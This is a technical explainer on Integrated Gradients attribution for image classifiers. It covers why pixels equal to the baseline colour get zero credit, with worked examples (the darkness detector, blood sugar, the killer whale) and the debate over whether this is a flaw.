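# Why Integrated Gradients ignores pixels that match its baseline, and the farthest-colour baseline proposed as a remedy

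## What does Integrated Gradients compute, and why does it need a baseline?

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a neural network's output. It assigns each input feature, such as a pixel in an image, a number called its attribution, which represents the feature's share in the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) presented the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

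For an image classifier, Integrated Gradients (IG) takes the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on a reference image, the baseline, and divides it among the image's pixels. The baseline represents the absence of whatever the image shows, and is usually plain black. Pixels that match the baseline get no credit, so the choice of baseline can affect which parts of an object appear in the explanation. Researchers have proposed several replacements for black. One of them, the farthest-colour baseline, sets each colour value to whichever end of its range is farther away.

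### Classifiers, gradients and saliency maps

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image and outputs one score for each class of object. The early IG experiments used GoogleNet, a network trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total, and its output is 1,000 scores. The raw scores, called logits, can take any value, and a final step called the softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. An explanation deals with one of these outputs at a time, usually that of the highest-scoring class. Below, f(x) is this output for the image x.

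The gradient of f with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel's value changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. If raising the value by 0.001 raises the output by 0.002, the gradient is 2. In a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the gradient is the weight. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the gradients are the weights of that function. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used these gradients to draw saliency maps, pictures in which brighter pixels count as more important. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all pixels.

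Such a map can highlight the wrong pixels. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, GoogleNet labels a photograph "reflex camera" with a softmax score of 0.9938, yet most of the pixels with large gradients lie to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network relied on those regions, the researchers blacked them out and ran it again. The score rose slightly, to 0.9966, and most of the large gradients still lay outside the camera. For this image, at least, gradients were a poor measure of importance.

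### Saturation

The researchers attributed this to saturation, meaning that the output flattens near the input, so the gradients there become tiny even for features that matter a great deal. If every pixel in a picture of a camera gets a little darker, the picture still shows a camera, and a confident network's score hardly changes. They took thirty random ImageNet photographs, scaled each from black up to full brightness, and recorded the top class's score along the way. The score flattened for all thirty, and for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits flattened too, so the softmax cannot be the only cause.

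Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x should get all the credit because it is the only variable. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so it gives x no credit. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, also gives 0. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, use the same function to criticise methods that multiply gradients by feature values, the newest of which date from 2025.

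IG averages the gradient along the whole path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

### The formula

For an image, IG does the same for all features together. It moves from the baseline x' to the input x along a straight line, and a number α between 0 and 1 marks the position on that line. The image at position α is x' + α(x − x'). With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30 percent of its brightness. The attribution of feature i is

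IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the line. The term in front of it, (x_i − x'_i), is the difference factor, which measures how far feature i is from its baseline value.

The difference factor comes from the chain rule. Write g(α) for the output at position α. When α grows by a tiny amount dα, feature i moves by (x_i − x'_i) dα, and the output changes by this movement times the gradient for feature i. Adding up over all features gives

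dg/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) × ∂f/∂x_i

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x'). The right side becomes the sum of the IG formula over all features. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the method the same way, from the gradient theorem for line integrals.

The derivation also proves completeness, the property that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x'). If the score is 0.99 on the photograph and 0.01 on the baseline, the attributions sum to 0.98, though some may be negative. Completeness holds for every baseline, even a bad one. It also holds for curved paths from the baseline to the input. Researchers call the whole family path methods, and IG is the straight-line case.

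Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not their individual values, so IG can satisfy it and still be affected by saturation. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, cut the path where the output had made 90 percent of its change and computed attributions for the two parts separately. On 2,500 ImageNet photographs and the Inception-v3 network, the cut came on average 28 percent of the way along. By completeness, the flat remainder of the path accounted for only a tenth of the sum. Yet its attributions were about 2.5 times as large in absolute value as those from the steep part, which is possible only because positive and negative values largely cancelled. For two other networks the ratio was about 1.8. The maps from the flat part also looked noisier. So IG does give credit to features whose gradients have vanished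 at the input, but much of what a viewer sees in the finished map may come from the part of the path where the output barely changed.

The gradients also depend on whether IG is applied to the logit or the softmax score. Ignoring the influence of the other classes, the gradient of the softmax score S is the gradient of the logit multiplied by S(1 − S). That factor is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at a score of 0.99, so it greatly shrinks the gradient where the network is already confident. Miglani and colleagues used logits, while the original IG experiments on photographs used softmax scores, and logit and softmax maps can differ for this reason alone.

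### Replacing the integral with a sum

A deep network has no convenient formula for the integral, so programs approximate it. They compute the gradients at m evenly spaced points on the line and take the average:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x'_i) × (1/m) × Σ_k ∂f(x' + (k/m)(x − x'))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

In the one-variable example with m = 5, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, and the attribution is 0.8 when it should be 1. With 25 steps it is 0.96.

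Completeness makes such errors detectable, because the attributions should sum to f(x) − f(x'). If the gap is large, the calculation needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check and found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent. The official tutorial of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, warns that an accurate result can take thousands of steps. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which presents a benchmark for explanation methods, tried between 300 and 30,000 steps for each image until the sum was precise enough. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which divides the change in output among routes through the network, had less difficulty. With a black baseline, on 1,012 validation images, the gap was below 1 percent of the output difference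 even with few steps, and 64 steps were plenty.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the total numerical error of the path integral. A small gap therefore means the total is accurate, but errors in single pixels can still cancel in the sum. The check also doesn't test whether the baseline was sensible.

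### The baseline as absence

IG gives each pixel a share of the difference between the classifier's output for the image and its output for a baseline. Cui and Fan compare this to the speed of a car, which means nothing without something stationary to measure it against. Sundararajan and colleagues appeal to the way people assign blame, which involves comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. However, a classifier has no input for "no pixel here", because every pixel must have some value, so the baseline has to represent absence with an ordinary image.

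Absence is easier to define in game theory, where a player can stay out of a game. The Shapley value divides a group's gains among its members. If the members join one at a time in random order, each member's share is the average increase in the group's gains when that member joins.

To apply this to a model, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, let a feature "join" by switching from its baseline value to its input value. IG is related to a continuous version, called the Aumann-Shapley method in economics, in which all the features join together, a little at a time. The two methods can divide credit differently. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), then the first number is always the smaller one along the straight line between them, so IG gives it the entire change of 1. The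 Shapley value gives each number one half, because whichever joins last produces the whole change.

Sundararajan and colleagues ask that the model's score on a baseline image be near zero. The attributions then add up to almost the full score on the input, so one can read them as shares of the prediction. They also ask that the baseline contain no signal of its own, which a low score does not guarantee. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. With that picture as the baseline, the attributions for a photograph of an elephant could reflect the altered microscope as well as the elephant.

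They suggested a black image, which meets both conditions for GoogleNet. They also allowed a random noise image, but thought black might show edges more cleanly. The TensorFlow tutorial also uses black and mentions white and random images as alternatives.

Some models do not give a black image a score near zero. Cui and Fan fed one to DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and scores what is in them, and it still produced boxes and class scores. They keep the black input and treat the model's output for it as the zero point. This fits the IG formula, which already subtracts f(x'), but the attributions then explain only the part of the output that exceeds the model's response to black. A user can find a baseline's score by running the model once, but whether an image is free of signal is much more a matter of judgement.

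### From attributions to a picture

IG produces three attributions for each pixel of a colour image, one per channel, but a saliency map shows only one brightness per pixel. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the online journal Distill, follows the common practice of summing the three attributions, taking the absolute value of the sum, and capping the result at the 99th percentile, so that the top 1 percent of pixels all appear at full brightness.

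The cap is needed because a few pixels usually have far larger values than the rest. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (*SmoothGrad*, 2017) note that a map may be almost entirely black without it. Taking the absolute value hides whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. Smilkov and colleagues found that this made the maps clearer for ImageNet photographs, perhaps because the sign can depend on the setting. For example, brightening a ball makes it stand out more against a dark background but less against a bright one. The sign can still be informative, though. Sundararajan and colleagues coloured positive and negative attributions differently when they explained a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs, and the lesions had positive rims and negative interiors.

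The order of the steps also affects how bright a pixel appears. If a pixel has channel attributions of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the Distill recipe sums them to 0 and the pixel is black. The TensorFlow tutorial takes absolute values before summing, which gives 0.6 and could make it one of the brightest pixels in the map. Sundararajan and colleagues displayed their ImageNet attributions by multiplying them by the pixels of the original image, so a black pixel stays black whatever its attribution.

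## Why do pixels that match the baseline get no credit?

The IG formula multiplies each feature's difference from the baseline by the average gradient along the path. If a pixel matches the baseline, that difference is 0, so its attribution is 0 however large the gradient. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues point out in *XRAI* (2019) that, with a black baseline, a pixel with the RGB values (0, 0, 0) gets an attribution of 0.

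*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) notes that any constant baseline, not just a black one, makes its own colour unimportant "by definition", so white pixels get no credit when the baseline is white. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, call the effect baseline blindness.

This effect applies to each colour channel separately. A pure red pixel has the values (1, 0, 0), so with a black baseline its green and blue attributions are 0 and only the red channel can receive credit. A pixel is certain to get no credit only if all three channels match the baseline.

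The colour of a baseline also depends on how the network's input is scaled. Kavak and Wachinger use pixel values from −1 to 1, so black is −1. A baseline filled with zeros, a common default, is mid-grey on that scale, so mid-grey pixels get no credit, rather than black ones.

### Pixels close to the baseline

A pixel that almost matches the baseline can get some credit, but the difference factor limits how much. The average gradient cannot be larger in size than the steepest gradient on the path, so

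|IG_i(x)| ≤ |x_i − x'_i| × M_i

where M_i is the largest absolute gradient for feature i anywhere on the path. Suppose black is 0 and white is 1. With a black baseline, a pixel at 0.02 needs an average gradient of 50 to get as much credit as a white pixel whose average gradient is 1.

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, say that such pixels need a "disproportionately large gradient" to register. They regard this as a bias that the baseline adds to the explanation, since the network itself may not favour bright pixels. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) makes the stronger claim that zero and near-zero inputs never appear on the map. This is true of zero inputs, but a near-zero input can appear if its gradient is large enough.

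### Four grey pixels

A strip of four grey pixels shows how much the baseline can matter. The pixels have the values 0.1, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.9, and the model adds them up to give an output of 2. Each pixel's gradient is therefore 1 everywhere, so its attribution equals its difference factor.

| Baseline | Pixel 0.1 | Pixel 0.49 | Pixel 0.51 | Pixel 0.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.9 | 2 |
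| White (1) | −0.9 | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.1 | −2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −0.4 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0 |

Swapping any two pixels leaves the output unchanged, so the model treats them all alike. Yet with a black baseline, the lightest pixel gets nine times as much credit as the darkest. With a white baseline, all the attributions are negative, because a white strip would score 4 and this one scores only 2. A saliency map of their absolute values would reverse the order, showing the darkest pixel nine times as bright as the lightest. With a mid-grey baseline, the two middle pixels get almost no credit, although together they supply half of the output.

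All three rows satisfy completeness. They also don't violate symmetry, another property that Sundararajan and colleagues prove for IG. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two interchangeable features only if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, and no two pixels in the strip have the same value. A user who checks IG's formal guarantees will therefore find no problem with these results.

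Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the zero baseline conflates "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". In the strip, the attributions equal the brightness values, so they show only that the model's weights are equal, and a reader would have to compare them with the image to see even that.

The first row is still defensible because the model adds up brightness. A pixel of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the total, and a black pixel adds nothing. This defence doesn't work for a model that responds to darkness.

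### A model that detects darkness

Take a model with one pixel as its input and the output

f(x) = max(0, 0.5 − x)

The model's output is 0 for any pixel at mid-grey or lighter, and rises to 0.5 as the pixel darkens to black. A black pixel (x = 0) therefore produces the highest possible output, and only that pixel could have caused it.

With a black baseline, the difference factor is 0 − 0 = 0, so the attribution is 0. The baseline is supposed to represent absence, but here the detector responds to it with the same score of 0.5. Completeness still holds because there is no change in output to explain.

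With a white baseline, the difference factor is 0 − 1 = −1, and the path runs from white to black. The gradient is 0 over the first half, where the pixel is lighter than mid-grey, and −1 over the second half, so it averages −0.5. The attribution is (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.5, which is the model's entire output.

For a nearly black pixel at x = 0.1, the output is 0.4, close to the maximum. The white baseline gives the pixel an attribution of 0.4, but the black baseline gives it −0.1 because the pixel is slightly less dark than the baseline. A map that shows the sign of each attribution would then mark this nearly black pixel as evidence against darkness.

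The same thing can happen outside images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk from medical data and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the high risk, although a level of 0 would be fatal. Similarly, *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photographs of skin lesions because black is strongly associated with melanoma.

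For the darkness detector, checking that the baseline scores near zero would reveal the problem, since black scores 0.5. However, a baseline can pass this check and still hide an important dark pixel. Consider a model that looks for a dark pixel next to a bright one:

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁) × x₂

If the first pixel is black and the second is white, the output is 1. Turning the first pixel white or the second black drops the output to 0, so it depends on both. All-black and all-white inputs both score 0, so either is an acceptable baseline by this test. But each baseline gives all the credit to the pixel of the opposite colour. A photograph of a dark object on a light background could raise the same problem, since the network's output may depend on the dark pixels even though an all-black image scores low.

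### Paths that are not straight

IG is only one of the path methods, so one might hope that a different route from the baseline to the image would give the matching pixels some credit. For a large class of routes it can't. Let γ(t) be the image at time t, with γ(0) = x' and γ(1) = x. The general formula for feature i is

attribution_i = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂x_i × γ_i'(t) dt

where γ_i'(t) is the speed at which feature i changes. On IG's straight line this speed is constant and equals the difference factor.

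*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls a path monotone if each feature moves in one direction only. It may rise or fall, and it may pause, but it never turns back. Suppose feature i starts and ends at the same value c, and suppose it never falls along the way. At any time t its value is then at least its starting value and at most its final value:

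c = γ_i(0) ≤ γ_i(t) ≤ γ_i(1) = c

So the feature equals c throughout. The same is true if it never rises, because the inequalities reverse. Its speed is therefore 0 at every moment, and the integral is 0 for any model whose gradients stay finite.

This result covers the straight line, traversed at any speed, and every other curve on which no feature reverses direction. Kavak and Wachinger list two methods that use such curves, Guided IG and Stick-Breaking Path Integration, which change the order in which the pixels move. The result also extends to averages over monotone paths that share a baseline, since an average of zeros is zero. The Shapley value for a single baseline averages over paths that switch one feature at a time, so it ignores matching pixels too. The proof doesn't cover averages over several baselines, because a pixel can match one baseline and differ from another.

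It also leaves out paths on which the feature moves away and comes back. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give an example with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The path has three straight pieces:

1. From (0, 0) to (0, 1), only x₂ moves. The output stays at 0, so neither feature gets anything.
2. From (0, 1) to (1, 1), only x₁ moves. The output rises to 1, and x₁ gets 1.
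3. From (1, 1) to (1, 0), only x₂ moves. The output falls back to 0, and x₂ gets −1.

The attributions are 1 and −1. The second feature gets credit even though it is 0 in both the baseline and the input. That credit comes entirely from the detour, and detours can produce almost any number. For the same model and the input (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature 0.5. Lundstrom and colleagues show that each clockwise lap around the unit square before following the straight line adds 1 to the first attribution and subtracts 1 from the second. After ten laps, the attributions are 10.5 and −9.5, which still sum to 1, as completeness requires.

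If the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions of each feature, even a detour gives the pixel no credit. Kavak and Wachinger show that in such a model every path attributes to feature i the value of its function at the input minus the value at the baseline. This is 0 if the feature has the same value in both. The four-pixel strip and the darkness detector are both additive, so the results above would change only with another baseline, not with another path. In the model that detects a dark pixel next to a bright one, the pixels interact, so a path that first brightens the black pixel and later darkens it again can give it credit.

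There is also a cost to giving up monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues consider methods with a fixed baseline that satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness holds.
- The attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the attributions for each model.
- A feature that the model does not depend on gets 0.
- No attribution is negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values.

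They prove that, for models with continuous gradients, the methods that satisfy all four conditions are exactly the monotone path methods and their averages. The result extends to ReLU networks under a technical condition on the paths. Combined with the argument above, this means a method with a single fixed baseline must break at least one of the four conditions to credit a feature that matches the baseline.

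One of the original arguments for IG relies on features that match the baseline getting zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. They say this follows from completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues supply the missing step that all the other features get exactly 0 because they match the baseline, so the whole change in output must be attributed to the feature that differs. This argument fails on a path with detours, where matching features can get non-zero attributions.

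### A large difference is not enough

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) splits IG into the same two factors, called Delta and Cumulated Gradients, and describes Delta as giving more weight to the samples farthest from the baseline. Delta sets only an upper limit on a pixel's credit for a given steepness, so a pixel far from the baseline still needs a large average gradient to get a large attribution.

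A feature gets 0, however far it is from its baseline value, if the model ignores it or if it has no effect along this particular path. In the earlier example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, the larger number gets 0 even though it is three times as far from its baseline value as the smaller one.

Gradients can also cancel. If a model responds most strongly to mid-grey and not at all to black or white, its output rises and then falls by the same amount on the way from a black baseline to a white pixel. The difference factor is 1, the largest possible on this scale, but the average gradient is 0, so the pixel gets no credit.

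Kapishnikov and colleagues found a less obvious case in a simulation with two pixels. Each function they built equals 1 when both pixels have the value 127, takes random values between 0 and 0.5 at the other points on a 20 by 20 grid, and is smoothly interpolated between grid points. At the peak, a small change to either pixel makes the output drop sharply. The two pixels have the same value, so any baseline of a single colour is equally far from both. For some of the functions, IG still gave one of the pixels an attribution of 0. The researchers traced this to the random values far from the peak, in the region the path crosses.

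Moving the baseline farther away may therefore leave a pixel's attribution unchanged. For the darkness detector and a black pixel, a baseline of 0.25 gives an attribution of 0.25, and a mid-grey baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5. A white baseline is twice as far away as mid-grey, but the detector outputs 0 for both, so the average gradient halves and the attribution stays at 0.5.

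## How does the effect show in real images, and is it a fault?

Baseline blindness appears in photographs whose main object is the same colour as the baseline. The usual baseline is black, so most published examples show black animals and other dark objects.

### A beetle, a whale and a goldfinch

In 2019, Kapishnikov and colleagues showed IG's results on a photograph of a black beetle. With a black baseline, IG gave no credit to the centre of the beetle and highlighted bright pixels in the background. When they combined a black and a white baseline, both dark and bright pixels got credit. They don't name the network used for this example, but their experiments used Inception and ResNet50, both trained on ImageNet.

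The first map alone could not show whether the network ignored the centre of the beetle or the formula hid it. In the second map, made from the same photograph, the dark pixels did get credit, so the black baseline was at least part of the reason they were missing from the first. Kapishnikov and colleagues write only that the dark pixels "may be more important" than the brighter ones.

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, from the same year, repeats the demonstration with the later Inception V4. One figure compares plain gradients, IG with a black baseline, and expected gradients, a variant of IG that averages over many baselines. IG, computed at 200 points along the path, fails to highlight the black pixels.

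The best-known examples come from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which also uses Inception V4. Its four photographs are from ImageNet's validation set, on which the network is more than 80 percent accurate. The network classified all four correctly and with high confidence, but two of the maps looked odd. The map for "killer whale" left out the black parts of the whale, and the map for "goldfinch" highlighted the green background.

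With a black baseline, only the whale's white patches can get credit, even if the network recognises the animal by the contrast between black and white. The same happens in the model that detects a dark pixel next to a bright one.

The goldfinch is harder to interpret. Green is some way from black, so the background can get a lot of credit, but the network may also have learned that goldfinches often sit among leaves. Sundararajan and colleagues described a similar case, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which IG highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as the insect, and took it as an example of the surroundings contributing to a prediction.

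The same article has an interactive figure that avoids this ambiguity. The reader picks a colour from a simplified version of a photograph, and that colour becomes the baseline. Pixels of the chosen colour then drop out of the map, even if they belong to the main object. This is the most convincing of the visual demonstrations because the photograph and the network stay the same, so only the change of baseline can explain why different pixels drop out.

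### Dark skin lesions

An attribution map that misses part of a whale does little harm, but in some medical images the evidence is in the dark areas. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* describes a ResNet-18 network trained on 2,400 photographs from HAM10000, a public collection of skin images, to distinguish melanoma from two benign kinds of skin lesion. The researchers rejected a black baseline because it would give the dark lesions almost no credit.

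They used random noise as the baseline and published no map with a black one, so this example is based only on the formula. It may also be a little overstated, since many lesions are brown, and a brown pixel with the values (0.4, 0.25, 0.2) would still get some credit with a black baseline. However, pale skin next to it with the values (0.9, 0.7, 0.6) would have difference factors two to three times as large, so healthy skin could get more credit than the lesion even where the network responds more strongly to the lesion.

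A black baseline could also hide a network's mistakes. Some of the paper's saliency maps highlight dark hairs on the skin, which are irrelevant to the diagnosis. A developer would want to know if a network relied on them, but hair is often as dark as the lesion, so IG with a black baseline could miss that reliance for the same reason.

Black can be a reasonable baseline for some medical images. According to the same paper, it is a common baseline for retinal photographs, where the empty border around the eye is also black.

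### Brightened and saturated photographs

Choi and colleagues tested the effect on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs that other researchers had deliberately degraded. They matched the type of damage to the baseline, using changes in brightness and saturation for the black baseline. In their examples, IG failed to pick out dark parts of the object, such as the hull of a boat and the top of a boot.

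Raising the saturation pushes a pixel's weaker channels towards 0. A dull brown of (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) might become (0.5, 0.2, 0), and its blue channel would then get no credit from IG. Brightening, by contrast, usually moves dark pixels away from black, so it should make them easier to see on the map. If a hull is still missing after brightening, the difference factor may not be the whole explanation, and the network may make little use of the hull.

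One could test this by repainting the hull in a lighter colour and checking whether the score for the boat falls. Choi and colleagues show these colour tests as pictures, without such a measurement.

### Judging the maps by eye

Most of this evidence is visual and covers only a few photographs. The article with the killer whale warns that four images are too few to judge a baseline by. Even a large study with human viewers would have a deeper problem, it adds, because people call a map good when it highlights the object they would have looked at themselves, and the network may have relied on something else.

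The researchers illustrate this with MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. They altered the top left corner of each image so that its brightness indicated the digit, and trained a network that was right more than 99 percent of the time. They then compared a map from expected gradients, which highlighted the corner, with one from a simple edge detector, which traced the digit neatly but used no information about the network. Removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, even though most people would prefer the edge detector's map.

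The same caution applies to the whale. A map that leaves out the black skin looks wrong to a person, but this alone doesn't prove that the network used the skin. The pictures do show that the maps behave as the formula predicts. Proving that IG can hide a feature the model depends on requires models simple enough to check by hand, such as the darkness detector.

The one numerical result comes from a dispute about something else. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained MNIST network with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared its IG maps before and after. They ignored the signs of the attributions and used the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. It stayed close to 1. This seemed to be a serious problem for IG, because an explanation of a trained network should change when the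 learned weights are replaced.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to this finding in *A Note about* and traced the high correlation largely to the black baseline. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline each of them gets an attribution of exactly 0, whether the network is trained or random. The two maps therefore agree on most of the image regardless of the network. To show how strong this effect is, they generated pairs of random lists of 784 positive numbers, one per pixel, and set the same positions to 0 in both lists. With half the positions at 0, the correlation was already above 0.8.

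They then repeated the comparison on 50 images, using only the pixels that were not black. The correlation fell sharply as soon as the last layer was random, but it levelled off at about 0.4 instead of 0. The difference factor was again the reason, because both maps are gradients multiplied by the same pixel values, even when the networks have nothing in common. Multiplying the image by purely random gradients gave an average correlation of 0.424, close to the observed level. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to 0.

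On MNIST, the baseline alone determined the attributions of about four in five pixels, and the image's brightness still affected the ranking of the rest. The figures for photographs could be quite different, since few photographs are 80 percent black.

### The case that zero credit is correct

Sundararajan and Taly, two of IG's three inventors, did not treat the zeros as a defect. They attributed the zeros to the choice of baseline and corrected Adebayo's test by leaving out the affected pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls the effect "central to the definition of a baseline", since nobody would want IG to highlight missing features.

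The argument is that every attribution explains a difference. An investigator explaining why a warehouse burned down will not blame oxygen, even though the fire needed it, because warehouses that don't burn contain just as much. Similarly, a black pixel gets no credit when an image is compared with a black one, because the pixel is the same in both and cannot account for the difference between them.

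Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ and the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), IG splits the credit equally between the two features. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value and gets 0, while the second gets the whole output of 1. They regard both results as valid because each explains how the output rose from the baseline used.

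Their survey also lists a formal requirement called missingness, under which any feature that equals its baseline value must get an attribution of 0. Missingness comes from the 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee that introduced SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of scoring a model with some features absent, the Shapley value is the only additive attribution that satisfies missingness and two other conditions. Anyone who calls IG's zero a fault is therefore also rejecting an assumption behind much of the field.

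MNIST suits this argument well. Black in these images means no ink, so a black baseline is a blank page and the map shows which ink affected the network's output. But an open 4 and a 9 may differ mainly in whether a stroke closes the top. If a network recognises the 4 by the gap, IG with a black baseline cannot attribute anything to the gap, because its pixels are black.

### The case that the baseline adds a bias

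Choi and colleagues argue that a fixed baseline introduces assumptions about colour that "are not present naturally in the pre-trained model". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also lists the effect as an important downside of black baselines and gives the example of a black camera, whose pixels can receive no attribution from IG.

The objection is to treating black as absence in a photograph, not to the arithmetic. A blank page has no digit on it, but a whale's black skin is as much a part of the whale as its white patches. IG treats the skin as missing because the user chose a black baseline, often by leaving the default setting unchanged.

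*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* raises a second doubt, that a black image may be an irrelevant comparison because it is usually a statistical outlier, unlike the photographs on which networks train. If the network treated black as the absence of everything, it should grow steadily more confident as the photograph fades in from black.

Choi and colleagues measured how closely confidence followed this pattern in six networks, where a score of 1 means that it rose at every step. The average was between 0.69 and 0.88 for five networks, but only 0.28 for EfficientNet-v2-s. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because saturation often keeps confidence nearly flat along most of the path, and small fluctuations there lower the score.

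### Blood sugar

The hypothetical patient with a blood sugar of 0 shows what the two positions amount to in practice. Suppose a model's risk score is 0 for any blood sugar of 70 or more, in milligrams per decilitre, and rises in a straight line to 1 as the level falls to 0:

risk(s) = max(0, 1 − s/70)

This model has the same form as the darkness detector. With a baseline of 0, the patient's blood sugar gets no credit, while with a baseline of 90, a normal level, it gets the whole score of 1.

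The attribution is more misleading for a patient with a blood sugar level of 20, as it was for the nearly black pixel. The patient's risk score is about 0.71, but with a baseline of 0 the attribution is 0.71 − 1 = −0.29, as if very low blood sugar protected the patient. With a baseline of 90, the attribution is 0.71.

A defender of IG can accept all of this and blame the choice of baseline. The attribution of −0.29 is correct as a comparison with a patient whose blood sugar is 0, because 20 is less dangerous than 0. A baseline of 0 also breaks the inventors' rule that the model's output should be near zero on the baseline, since this model gives a blood sugar of 0 the highest risk.

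But the defence works only if there is a better baseline. Blood sugar has a normal level, and a doctor who asks why a patient is at risk means "compared with a healthy person". Pixels have no normal colour, and replacing black with white or grey moves the problem to objects of that colour, as the interactive figure shows. For photographs, then, telling the user to choose a better colour doesn't answer the objection.

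Most people who look at the killer whale map want to know which parts of the picture the network used, not how the photograph differs from a black rectangle. For that purpose, the missing skin is a fault, even though IG has calculated exactly what it is defined to calculate.

### Recoding the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether a saliency map can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST images coded from 0 for black to 1 for white. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0. To compensate, they adjusted the first layer's biases, the constants it adds to its weighted sums.

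If w is a neuron's list of weights, b₁ its old bias and m the shift, the new bias is

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

The neuron's sum for a shifted image is then w·(x + m) + b₁ − w·m, which equals w·x + b₁, the same as before. Both versions of the network therefore had the same output and gradients for every digit, and the same accuracy of 98.3 percent.

The two versions produced different IG maps when the researchers used a baseline of zeros, but identical maps when they set the baseline to the lowest pixel value in the data.

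Subtracting 1 from each pixel in the previous section's four-pixel strip gives −0.9, −0.51, −0.49 and −0.1, and the model now has to add 4 to their sum to produce its old output of 2. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions equal these new pixel values. They match the attributions for a white baseline in the old coding, because zero used to mean black and now means white. On MNIST, the same change moves the blind spot from the background to the white strokes of the digit.

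The lowest pixel value avoids this because it is black in both codings. In general, if the baseline moves by the same shift m as the image, the difference factor is

(x_i + m_i) − (x'_i + m_i) = x_i − x'_i

and the gradients at corresponding points on the path are equal, so the map stays the same.

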